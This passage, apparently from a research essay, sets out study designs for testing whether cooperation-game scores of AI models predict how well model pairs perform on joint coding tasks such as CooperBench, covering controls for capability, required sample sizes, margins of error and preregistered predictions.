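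Suppose game and work scores correlate at 0.5, while capability correlates at 0.6 with the game score and 0.7 with the work score. Controlling for capability would reduce the correlation between game and work scores to 0.14. The best measure of capability here is each model's solo result on the work tasks, because it reflects the coding skill that those tasks require. The study would then test whether the game score helps to predict which of two models with equal solo results is the one whose performance drops less when it works in a pair.

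The number of models a study needs depends on how strong a correlation it has to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 30 models if the correlation is 0.5, about 85 if it is 0.3, and about 400 if it is 0.14. Even 85 models may be hard to assemble, and models from the same developer resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. One safeguard is to leave out each developer in turn and check whether the other models' results still predict the scores of that developer's models.

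Every model should also run in the same harness and on enough tasks. With 47 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which could hide most differences between models. CooperBench's 652 tasks come from only 34 groups of features, so, as with stories, the margin of error should reflect differences between groups.

An evaluator may not be able to test hundreds of models, so a second design looks more practical. It builds on the finding that, for people, the effects of experimental changes carried over from the laboratory better than individual differences did. The evaluator tests six models with ten changes, such as a charge for overspending, a rule that agents must confirm each promise, or a limit on messages. Making each change in both the game and the job gives 60 pairs of effects to compare. The pairs aren't independent, because each model and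 each change appears in many of them. But the comparison would show whether a company can use a cheap game to choose the rules for an expensive job. Differences in general capability also matter less, because each pair compares effects on the same model.

Either study should finish by testing a prediction about a new model. When the model comes out, the evaluator runs the game, publishes a prediction of how well pairs of that model will do the job, and only then has them do it, so that nobody can adjust the prediction to fit the result.
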